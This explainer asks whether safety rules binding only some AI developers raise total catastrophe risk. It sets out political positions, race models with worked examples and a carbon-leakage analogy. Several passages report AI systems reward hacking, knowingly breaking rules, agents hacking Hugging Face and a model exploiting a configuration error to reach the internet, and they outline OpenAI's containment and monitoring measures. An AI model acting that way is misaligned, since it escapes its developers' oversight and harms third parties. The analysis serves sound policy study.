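# Do Safety Requirements on Some AI Developers Backfire When Rivals Do Not Adopt Them?

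## The claim, its versions and who holds them

Safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) rarely bind everyone who builds it. For example, a government might require AI developers in its territory to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, while developers in a rival country face no such duty. The tests take time, staff and computing power, and the rival's developers can devote all of theirs to their next model. A safety rule that binds some developers and not their rivals is a unilateral safety requirement, whether a legislature makes it or a company adopts it for itself. Some critics conclude that such a rule leaves the world less safe than having no rule. Its defenders answer that it removes some of the danger without adding any.

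The argument is mostly about frontier developers (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), the few companies whose models are the most capable at a given time. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that these models now solve complex, multistep problems on their own and write their makers' internal code, and that some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

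### Three different claims

"It won't work if the others don't do it" can mean at least three things. The shortfall claim, the mildest, is that a unilateral requirement achieves less than a common rule, which would apply the same requirement to every competing developer. The futility claim is that the requirement achieves nothing, because developers not bound by it will create whatever danger the bound ones avoid. The backfire claim is that the requirement raises total risk, meaning the probability that any developer's system, anywhere, causes a catastrophe.

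A hypothetical example shows how the three claims differ. Suppose total risk is 20% with no rule and would be 10% under a common rule. If the one-sided rule lowers it to 15%, only the shortfall claim is true. If total risk stays at 20%, the futility claim is true. The rule has backfired only if total risk rises above 20%.

If the shortfall claim is true, and a one-sided rule lowers risk to, say, 15% instead of 10%, that is a good reason to want a common rule but no reason to scrap the one-sided rule in the meantime. Anyone making the backfire claim must also explain how making one developer more careful makes the others more dangerous, or puts a more dangerous developer in the lead, by enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra care. Politicians who say that regulation means losing to China seldom say which of the three claims they are making.

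### Whose rule, and which rivals

Who counts as a rival also depends on who is bound. If a single company binds itself, for instance by promising not to release a model until it passes certain tests, its rivals are the other companies competing for the same customers and investors. If a state or country binds the developers under its law, the rivals are developers in other jurisdictions. If a group of allied countries agrees on a rule, the rivals are only those outside the group.

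American politicians have fought over rules at each of these levels. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual states, but it never became law. The law professor Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the ban's supporters warned the United States would lose to China without it. He also describes Washington pressing its allies to regulate less. At the company level, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026. AP reports that the accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

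The same rule can be common to some developers and unilateral relative to others. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an American advocacy group, wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. If Congress required every American developer to undergo them, OpenAI and Anthropic would carry equal burdens, but both could still complain about a Chinese developer that did not have to be audited.

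### Accidents, and a rival's victory

The word "risk" covers different fears in this debate. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) separate three dangers of a race between the United States and China: a rival gets ahead, the two powers go to war, or humans lose control of the AI.

Loss of control is an accident risk, and any developer's system may cause it. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways of collecting the reward, and some have knowingly broken rules to do so. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a developer may not learn which goal a system has until the system meets a situation that training did not cover. These problems do not depend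 on the developer's nationality, and a system that nobody can control is about as dangerous in the United States as in China.

The fear of a rival's victory is nearly the opposite, because the danger comes from owners whose system does exactly what they wish. In a remark quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Vice President JD Vance has said that if America pauses to focus on safety, it may find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The fear of war fits neither description neatly. Rendall and his co-authors worry that a state might take military risks because it believes, correctly or not, that its rival is about to pull decisively ahead.

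The distinction matters for the backfire claim because total risk, as defined above, counts catastrophes from AI systems, and a country can fall behind economically or militarily without one. So a person can accept that a unilateral requirement lowers total risk and still oppose it because they think defeat would be worse. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made this comparison when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and those its developers intend.) In a 2025 strategy paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind an adversary, much as some people in the Cold War thought defeat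 was worse than risking a nuclear war.

### Why people expect the first to win

People who fear a rival's victory in AI believe that arriving first brings unusually large benefits. Some of these are ordinary commercial and political advantages. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan is based on the premise that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

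The more dramatic version starts from the fact that AI systems already do much of the engineering work on AI. If each generation helps build a better one sooner, progress may keep accelerating (an "intelligence explosion"), and a lead of some months could become permanent. The leader could also copy its systems until they outnumbered people. Some analysts imagine the leading state using them to cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and his co-authors cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), and others who expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly.

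Another argument for being first rests on accident risk itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a widely read series of essays from June 2024, urged the United States to compete hard partly because a comfortable lead would let the leader slow down at the critical moment and put extra work into alignment, which it could not do with a rival close behind. This is much closer to a true backfire claim than the remarks about Chinese domination are, since on this view a requirement that uses up the lead early may leave none for later, when caution matters most.

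### The argument from competition with China

Trump has made the political case most often, and his position has moved a little. On 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether he agreed. He replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he granted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, and argued that winning would itself help to address the risks. That last point, if he meant it literally, is about total risk, while much of the rest of his case is about the danger of losing the race.

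That same month Trump told an audience by telephone that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". By November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, he had softened. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes more of the interview, including the sentence "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Taken alone, that is the futility claim that the technology will arrive either way. But Trump added that if it arrived in China first, the United States would be at "an unbelievable disadvantage", which is again the fear of a rival's victory.

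Vance's version is harder to pin down. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. In September 2026 he called on Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). But he was suspicious of the companies asking for those rules and said their request might be a "Trojan Horse". Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him, quotes his advice to the companies' chief executives: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." A company that followed this advice would be adopting the strictest kind of unilateral requirement. He also suggested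 building defences in case it was already too late to stop.

The argument in Congress predates Trump's quarrel with Amodei and crosses party lines. Announcing a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. His warning is about the stakes, and one can accept it while favouring strict rules. Representative Jodey Arrington of Texas argued in September 2026 that the United States should err on the side of innovation. *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* (Foxhall and Dey, 2026) reports that a former chief executive of the job-search company Indeed called Arrington's point about needing to beat China false.

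Developers have used the argument too. In submissions to the US government in March 2025, both of which Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

Yet the people who run these companies may privately want the opposite. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports a February 2026 remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He said that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove its chief. Russell presented this as his belief about what the company heads want, and they do not say it themselves in the article. His reasons concern what would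 happen to a company that held back, not whether the world would then be safer or less safe. He concluded that governments should step in.

### Those who reject the argument

One group of critics denies that there is a race of the kind politicians describe. The Homeland Security News Wire article says the idea of a race that America must win at all costs is wrong both as a description and as a guide to conduct. Rendall and his co-authors point out that neither country shows the secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has itself loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were in a race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and says that "US-associated actors" built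 and promoted nearly the whole story. But they caution that China may start racing if it comes to believe that America already is.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes a government that would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of one. He also seems to assume that China would not go to war to prevent an American monopoly. They want the United States to pursue safety both on its own and with others.

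Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are in an AI race, and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win it. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it works only if three assumptions are all true. The first is that the speed a country gains by deregulating would give it a lasting lead, but he thinks AI capabilities spread to rivals within months. The second is that regulation seriously slows developers down. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can speed development up. The third is that being ahead without safeguards would make the country more secure. Abiri thinks it would make the country less secure, first through cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation, then through wider access to biological weapons, and in the long run through systems that nobody can control.

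*Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China, but it may harm US security* (2026), an article in The Conversation by a scholar of international relations and technology, argues most directly that an unregulated American industry endangers the United States more than a surge in Chinese capabilities would. As part of its evidence, it cites a September 2026 Anthropic report on foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, who had used its Claude models for hacking, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. The article also contradicts Trump by pointing out that Beijing imposed its first major set of AI regulations in 2021. Chinese developers therefore do work under rules, whether or not those rules help prevent catastrophic accidents.

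Others would avoid the problem by binding the United States and China at once. In September 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. That month, China's representative at the United Nations called for a global framework based on consensus. Trump has turned this down as well. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), and he has repeatedly given the race with China as his reason. If he holds to that position, any requirement the Democrats pass when they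 take over Congress in 2027 will be unilateral.

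## How a rule on one developer changes the total risk

A safety requirement on one developer backfires only if slowing that developer does more harm than the added safety does good. Whether this happens depends on whether a catastrophe can come only from the race winner's system or from any frontier developer's system. The worked examples use invented probabilities to illustrate the arithmetic, and these are not estimates of the real danger.

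### If only the winner's system matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the founding race models of AI. A race model is a mathematical model of developers who gain by arriving first and can go faster by taking more risk. In this one, several teams compete to build the first true AI. A team's score is its capability minus the precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, because a team whose careless system caused a disaster sooner would have built the AI first and so won.

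The same assumption gives a simple test for backfire. Suppose there are two developers, a leader whom the rule binds and a rival whom it does not. Then let

- q be the leader's chance of arriving first if there is no rule,
- r be the chance that the leader's system causes a catastrophe if it arrives first without the rule, and r' the same chance with the rule,
- s be the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe if it arrives first,
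- d be the amount by which the rule lowers q.

Without the rule, total risk is qr + (1 − q)s. With the rule, the leader arrives first with probability q − d and the rival with probability 1 − q + d, so total risk is (q − d)r' + (1 − q + d)s. Subtracting the old total from the new one leaves d(s − r') − q(r − r'). The rule therefore backfires only if

d(s − r') > q(r − r').

The right-hand side is the rule's benefit. The leader would have won with probability q, and its system is now safer by r − r'. The left-hand side is the added risk from displacement, which occurs when the rule causes an unregulated rival to finish first instead of the regulated leader. This happens with probability d, and the rival's system is more dangerous than the leader's improved one by s − r'.

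Suppose the leader's chance of winning is q = 0.8, and the risk is r = 0.20 if the leader wins and s = 0.30 if a rival wins. Total risk without a rule is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.22. A strong rule halves the leader's risk to r' = 0.10, while a weak rule lowers it only to r' = 0.18. Total risk under either rule then depends on how much the rule reduces the leader's chance of winning.

| Leader's chance of arriving first | Total risk under the strong rule | Total risk under the weak rule |
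|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (no speed lost) | 0.14 | 0.204 |
| 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.216 |
| 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.228 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.240 |
| 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.252 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.264 |

The strong rule backfires only if the leader's chance falls below 0.40, half of what it was, while the weak rule backfires below about 0.67. But comparing the rules within a row makes the strong rule look too good, because each row assumes that both rules reduce the leader's chance equally, and stricter tests probably take longer. If the strong rule cut the leader's chance to 0.35 and the weak one only to 0.75, the strong rule would raise total risk to 0.23 and the weak one would lower it to 0.21. The effect on total risk depends on how much safety a rule adds relative to how much of the lead it uses up. A rule that only adds paperwork takes time but leaves r' equal to r, so it backfires at any positive d if the rival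 is more dangerous than the leader.

The inequality can be rewritten as d/q > (r − r')/(s − r'), where d/q is the fraction of its chance of winning that the leader loses. If s is no larger than r, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the inequality cannot hold, because the leader cannot lose more than all of its chance. So if only the winner's system matters, and the rival's own risk stays the same, a rule that makes the leader safer can backfire only if the rival is more dangerous than the leader would have been with no rule at all, not just more dangerous than the regulated leader.

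*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause to maximise safety. Either state causes a catastrophe with probability 15% if it races and wins, but never if it pauses and wins. Suppose one state is the frontrunner and would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice. If the states are fairly sure what it takes to build the technology, pausing alone cuts the frontrunner's chance of winning to about 47%, by the paper's formulas. Yet total risk falls from 15% if both race to about 8%, because the rival is no more dangerous than a racing frontrunner and there is now a good chance that a safe system comes first.

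The test also assumes that the rule lowers r, but a delay might not lower it. In a model from the economist Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), slower progress helps because safety research has more time to work before each new level of capability. If that research produced nothing, delay would add to the danger by exposing people to dangerous systems for longer. Aschenbrenner's worry also applies here, because a rule might use up a lead that the leader would have spent on safety work. In that case r' could be higher than r, and total risk could rise even if the leader still won.

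### If any frontier system can cause the catastrophe

The winner-only assumption requires that the race ends when somebody wins. Roussel and his co-authors list this among the limits of their model, because a losing state could still build its own superintelligence, which would change the chance of losing control. Gan assumes instead that a catastrophe from any lab's frontier system destroys what every lab has at stake. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster likewise ends both firms' profits for good, which can give a rival its own reason to slow down.

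Now r and s are the chances that the leader's and the rival's systems cause a catastrophe at some point, whoever arrives first. If the two risks are independent, the world escapes only if both systems turn out safe, and total risk is

1 − (1 − r)(1 − s).

With the same invented numbers, total risk starts at 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, twice the earlier figure, because both systems now have to go right. The strong rule lowers it to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and the weak rule to about 0.43.

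The formula does not include d, so losing the lead does not by itself change total risk. Anyone who thinks the rule backfires therefore has to explain why it makes the rival's own system more dangerous. The rival's risk would have to rise from 0.30 to above about 0.38 for the strong rule to backfire, but only to about 0.32 for the weak rule.

The risk from the rival could rise if customers and investors moved to it and it reached dangerous capabilities sooner, with less safety work done. It could also rise if the leader would have used a safe system to protect everyone from unsafe ones, but the rule delays the leader until it is too late to do so. But the risk could fall because a slower leader gives followers less to learn from. Followers make some of their progress through diffusion, which means learning from the leader through published work, copied model outputs, hired staff or theft.

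Remmelt (2026), in *If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?*, asks readers to write a policy for an AI company whose chief executive accepts eight premises that are hard to reconcile. Some favour staying ahead, because a company that falls behind loses the power to make the most advanced AI safer, while one that leads can try to distribute a safer version than the "bad guys" would. But the chief executive also accepts that those rivals will learn from the company and catch up faster, and that if anyone ever builds an existentially unsafe version, everyone dies. Given those last two premises, staying ahead speeds up development of the systems the company fears, and its own safe version helps only if it somehow stops anyone from building an unsafe one.

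Gan uses an illustrative calculation to show how much one developer's restraint might reduce a shared risk. Three labs race through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, and total risk is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Total risk falls to 57% if one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, and to 6% if a common rule holds all three labs to that level.

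So one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does, which supports the shortfall claim, not the backfire claim. The other two labs slow down somewhat in response, but the result does not depend on that. Gan's figures imply a total risk of about 61% if they had carried on at 50%.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the developers' systems fail independently. Developers use similar methods, and a flaw in a shared method could make all their systems fail. Suppose the leader's system fails only when the rival's would fail too. Total risk is then 0.30 both before and after the rule, however safe the leader becomes. In that case the futility claim is true, although the rule has not backfired. If the failures overlap only partly, the rule still reduces total risk, but by less than the formula implies.

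### The leakage rate

Climate economists have long had a measure of how rules that bind only some polluters affect emissions elsewhere. When one group of countries cuts its emissions, energy-intensive factories may move to other countries, and falling demand may make fossil fuels cheaper for everyone else. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines carbon leakage as the rise in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the fall inside them. If leakage exceeds 100%, the action increases global emissions. Most of the modelled rates in the report are far below 100%.

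For AI, the leakage rate is the rise in risk from unregulated developers divided by the fall in risk from regulated ones. If only the winner's system matters, total risk rises exactly when leakage exceeds 100%, because the leader and the rival cannot both arrive first and so their contributions to total risk add up. Suppose the strong rule cuts the leader's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. The leader's contribution falls by 0.10, from 0.16 to 0.06, while the rival's rises by 0.06, from 0.06 to 0.12. The leakage rate is therefore 60%, and total risk falls. Under the weak rule, the same loss of speed gives a leakage rate of about 115%, so total risk rises.

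If any frontier system can cause the catastrophe, the threshold is approximately 100%. Multiplying out the formula for total risk gives r + s − rs, where rs is the chance that both systems would have caused a catastrophe. When the two risks are small and independent, rs is tiny, so the rule backfires roughly when the rival's risk rises by more than the leader's falls. Suppose a rule cuts the leader's risk from 2% to 1% and the rival's risk starts at 3%. The rule backfires if the rival's risk rises by more than about 0.98 percentage points, a leakage rate of 98%.

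With large risks the overlap matters. Writing s' for the rival's risk after the rule, the exact condition for backfire is

(s' − s)/(r − r') > (1 − s)/(1 − r').

In the example with the strong rule, the right-hand side is 0.7/0.9, so the threshold is 78%. It is below 100% because in some of the cases where the rule stops the leader's system from causing a catastrophe, the rival's system would have caused one anyway.

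Gan avoids this complication by adding hazards instead of probabilities. A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and a total risk of P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P). The hazards of independent systems add exactly, so measuring leakage in hazards makes the threshold 100% whatever the size of the risks.

The leakage rate can also be negative, according to *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review of the evidence on schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. In AI, this would happen if a rule on the leader also made the rival safer, for instance because the rival copied the new tests or had less to learn from a slower leader.

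### If a rival's victory is itself a harm

Total risk does not include the harm that Vance and Hegseth fear from a Chinese victory, but race models can include it. Armstrong and his co-authors give each team a utility of 1 if it succeeds safely, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

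Let v be the harm of a rival's safe victory, as a fraction of the harm of a catastrophe. The expected harm of a rival's victory is s + (1 − s)v, because the rival's system either causes a catastrophe, with probability s, or works safely and leaves the rival in charge. Replacing s with this expression in the winner-only test shows when the rule does more harm than good, counting the harm of a rival's safe victory.

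Even a small v of 0.1 raises the harm attached to the rival's victory from 0.30 to 0.37. The strong rule then does more harm than good if the leader's chance of winning falls below about 0.50, up from 0.40. With v = 0.5, the limit is about 0.65 for the strong rule and about 0.77 for the weak rule, so the weak rule reduces total harm only if it barely slows the leader. A rule can also backfire when the rival is as careful as the leader, because the rival's victory is still the worse outcome.

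The value of v depends on how bad one judges a rival's safe win and a catastrophe to be. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe, so v is W/(1 + C). If the loser gets nothing from a rival's safe win (W = 1), v is 0.5 when a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1) and 0.1 when it is nine times as bad (C = 9). Armstrong's team excluded enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

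The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the strong rule cuts the leader's chance to 0.45, total risk falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.21, but with v = 0.1 the expected harm rises from about 0.23 to 0.25. That harm is calculated from the American side, though. A Chinese official would count an American victory as the loss and see a rule that slowed American developers as a gain, but would get the same figure for total risk.

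### The argument from uneven adoption

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that safeguards can backfire even when no law requires them. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) In its account, safety researchers keep showing that more safeguards are necessary, but without government enforcement only cautious labs adopt them, and those labs slow down. Reckless labs attract the investment, and their better models help them build the next ones faster, until the cautious labs are "virtually obsolete". The post recommends more lobbying and policy work, so that the safeguards apply to every lab and those that evade the checks pay fines.

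The argument has four premises, each about the variables in the winner-only formula. More capable labs improve faster, so a small early delay grows into a large d. Cautious labs develop more slowly than reckless ones, which makes d positive to begin with. Reckless labs are more likely to kill everyone, so s is larger than r. Without strong advocacy, cautious labs adopt more of the new safeguards than reckless ones do, so r falls to r' while s stays roughly the same.

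All four can be true and total risk can still fall. Suppose the new safeguards work as well as the strong rule and cut the cautious lab's chance of arriving first from 0.8 to 0.5. The reckless lab is much more likely to lead, as the post predicts, but total risk falls from 0.22 to 0.20. The post argues that the lab in the lead will typically be more reckless, but it does not compare this effect with how much safer the cautious labs have become. Its conclusion follows if the early delay compounds until the cautious labs have almost no chance of arriving first, because total risk then approaches the reckless lab's 0.30 however good the safeguards are.

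Much therefore depends on d. The post describes the premise that caution slows labs down as perhaps its weakest. It acknowledges that the top labs have similar capabilities despite their differences over safety, but it predicts that their capabilities will diverge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the premise some support, warning that a developer that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. This is a reason to expect d to be above zero, but it doesn't show how far above.

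Most of the post's caveats are reasons d might be small or even negative. Safety testing might come to need little computing power. Investors might prefer safe labs because public failures drive away funding, though the post argues that they would then be funding more safety work than they do. Business customers might also prefer safe labs, but perhaps for protection against data leaks, which has little to do with extinction. Reckless labs might also suffer failures that set them back more than caution sets back the others. The post considers this doubtful because an advanced misaligned system may not show its misalignment until it is too late. Another caveat, about s, is that the reckless winner would be less dangerous if even the worst labs adopted a few of the new safeguards.

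The backfire argument is weaker if any frontier system can cause the catastrophe. Suppose the cautious lab falls so far behind that it gives up and its risk drops to zero. Total risk then equals the reckless lab's risk, which would have to rise from 0.30 to above 0.44 to exceed the total risk when both labs were racing.

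## How much speed a safety requirement costs

A safety requirement that doesn't slow the leading developer doesn't change its chance of arriving first, so it can't cause a more dangerous rival to win the race. How much a requirement slows the leader depends on what the developer has to do and whether it delays release or development. If a rule delays release, customers wait for a finished model, but researchers can still use it to build the next one. Only a delay to development directly sets the leader back in the race to the most capable systems, because the next model comes later.

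### Safety plans and incident reports

American state laws on frontier developers mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks) and report serious safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, usually with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also sets deadlines based on the incident's severity, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

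Hardly any of this delays development or release. Incident reports come after the event, and policy staff can write a framework while researchers train models. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This is unlikely to hold up training, because the statement consists of things like office addresses, the names of major owners and contact details, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

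There seems to be no published estimate of how much time or money frontier developers spend complying with the state laws. A fiscal analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature lists costs to the state, such as enforcing the protections for whistleblowers. The closest American figure is for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed for AI developers. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* gives the official estimate for the first year as 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. AEI, a think tank, believes official estimates are too low, but its evidence is the answers of three chatbots, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Even the highest answer is about seven months of one employee's time, which is very little for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, New York's threshold for a large developer.

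Estimates for the EU's AI Act are higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate, made three years before the EU adopted the Act, that compliance could make up as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system. It also cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither is specific to frontier models. A frontier developer would barely notice €400,000, but 17% of its costs would be an enormous sum. Neither estimate shows how many weeks a developer would lose.

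### Testing before release

Requiring a model to pass tests before release delays it for as long as the tests and any repairs take. The American state laws are milder. New York requires a transparency report by the time a model is deployed, and Illinois's SB 315 includes a similar requirement, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The developer cannot release the model until the report is ready, but it can write the report while running tests it would have run anyway. Illinois will also require independent audits from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These audits are annual, so they need not delay any particular model.

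Even a strict test at release would do little to slow research, because the developer could use the model in-house until it passed. This matters more as AI does more of the research. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. A delayed release could still slow development by reducing sales, which would leave the developer less to spend on chips.

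Testing only at release does nothing about accidents inside the company. New York requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This is another reporting duty, so it takes little time. If a developer instead had to pass a test before its own researchers could use a new model, the test would delay development as well as release.

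### Security

The RAISE Act requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer protects its models' weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Protecting them can slow development, because researchers work more slowly on isolated networks and with restricted permissions, but estimates of the size of the slowdown are hard to find.

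OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much safety controls can slow development. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then cut its riskier training and testing off from the internet and put stronger barriers around any code that a model writes. It did this mainly to contain its models rather than to prevent theft. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it does not quantify the delays.

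OpenAI's detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it monitors. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model has to attempt many tasks to learn from them.

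### Limits on training

The rules in California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not limit how much a developer may train, but several proposals would. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) examines some of them, including a temporary pause, a rule that researchers may use only models at least a certain number of months old, and a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. Each can delay development, as a pause is designed to do.

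A requirement to do more safety research need not slow a developer down. Gan considers a rule that makes the developer devote a minimum share of its compute to safety and take that share from the compute that serves its customers. Capability research continues as before, but customers get less compute. If the developer took the same compute from capability research, its next model would come later.

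Nobody can know in advance how long a risk ceiling will delay a developer. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if safety research made no progress, so the research has to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take about 17 months in total if the developer put all its compute into safety, but that figure depends on a guess about how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive, the same work would take about 34 months, more than the 30 that the scenario allows for all of development.

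### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has stopped some of its training twice since July, both times because of its own safety standards, not a law. On 20 July, after the Hugging Face attack came to light, it shut down a service that its training runs needed, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff used smaller runs to check the new safeguards.

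On 7 August OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities. It then restricted Astra to its most secure environments. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But they shifted computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures the total fell only about 2%.

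So a restriction on one model may greatly slow work on that model while slowing the company's research much less. But the figures cover only one week, and they measure computing power rather than progress. An experiment on a weaker model may teach researchers less than the Astra experiment it replaced.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Together the two pauses lasted less than four weeks. The total delay to OpenAI's research may be longer, because some work stayed suspended after the first pause until engineers moved it to the new environments.

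Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a release costs a company sales, but it slows research only if the company also restricts its own use of the model.

### Why a cut in research delays arrival less than in proportion

If a rule does force a developer to do less capability research, the resulting delay can be estimated with a formula from Gan's model of competing laboratories. In the model, a lab at full speed spends half of its computing power on making models more capable (a research share of 50%) and takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists.

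A lab's pace of progress depends on how much its current model helps with research and on its research compute raised to a power ε. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. He also assumes that the lab's total compute doubles every six months. If the share used for research stays fixed, the lab's research capacity doubles every 12 months, a growth rate γ of ln 2/12 a month.

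The lab has to accumulate a fixed amount of research to get from the start of the period to the end. With a research share of x, the amount it has accumulated after T months is proportional to x^ε(exp(γT) − 1). At full speed the share is x0 and the period lasts T0 months. Setting the two amounts equal gives the arrival time T(x):

exp(γT(x)) = 1 + (x0/x)^ε (exp(γT0) − 1).

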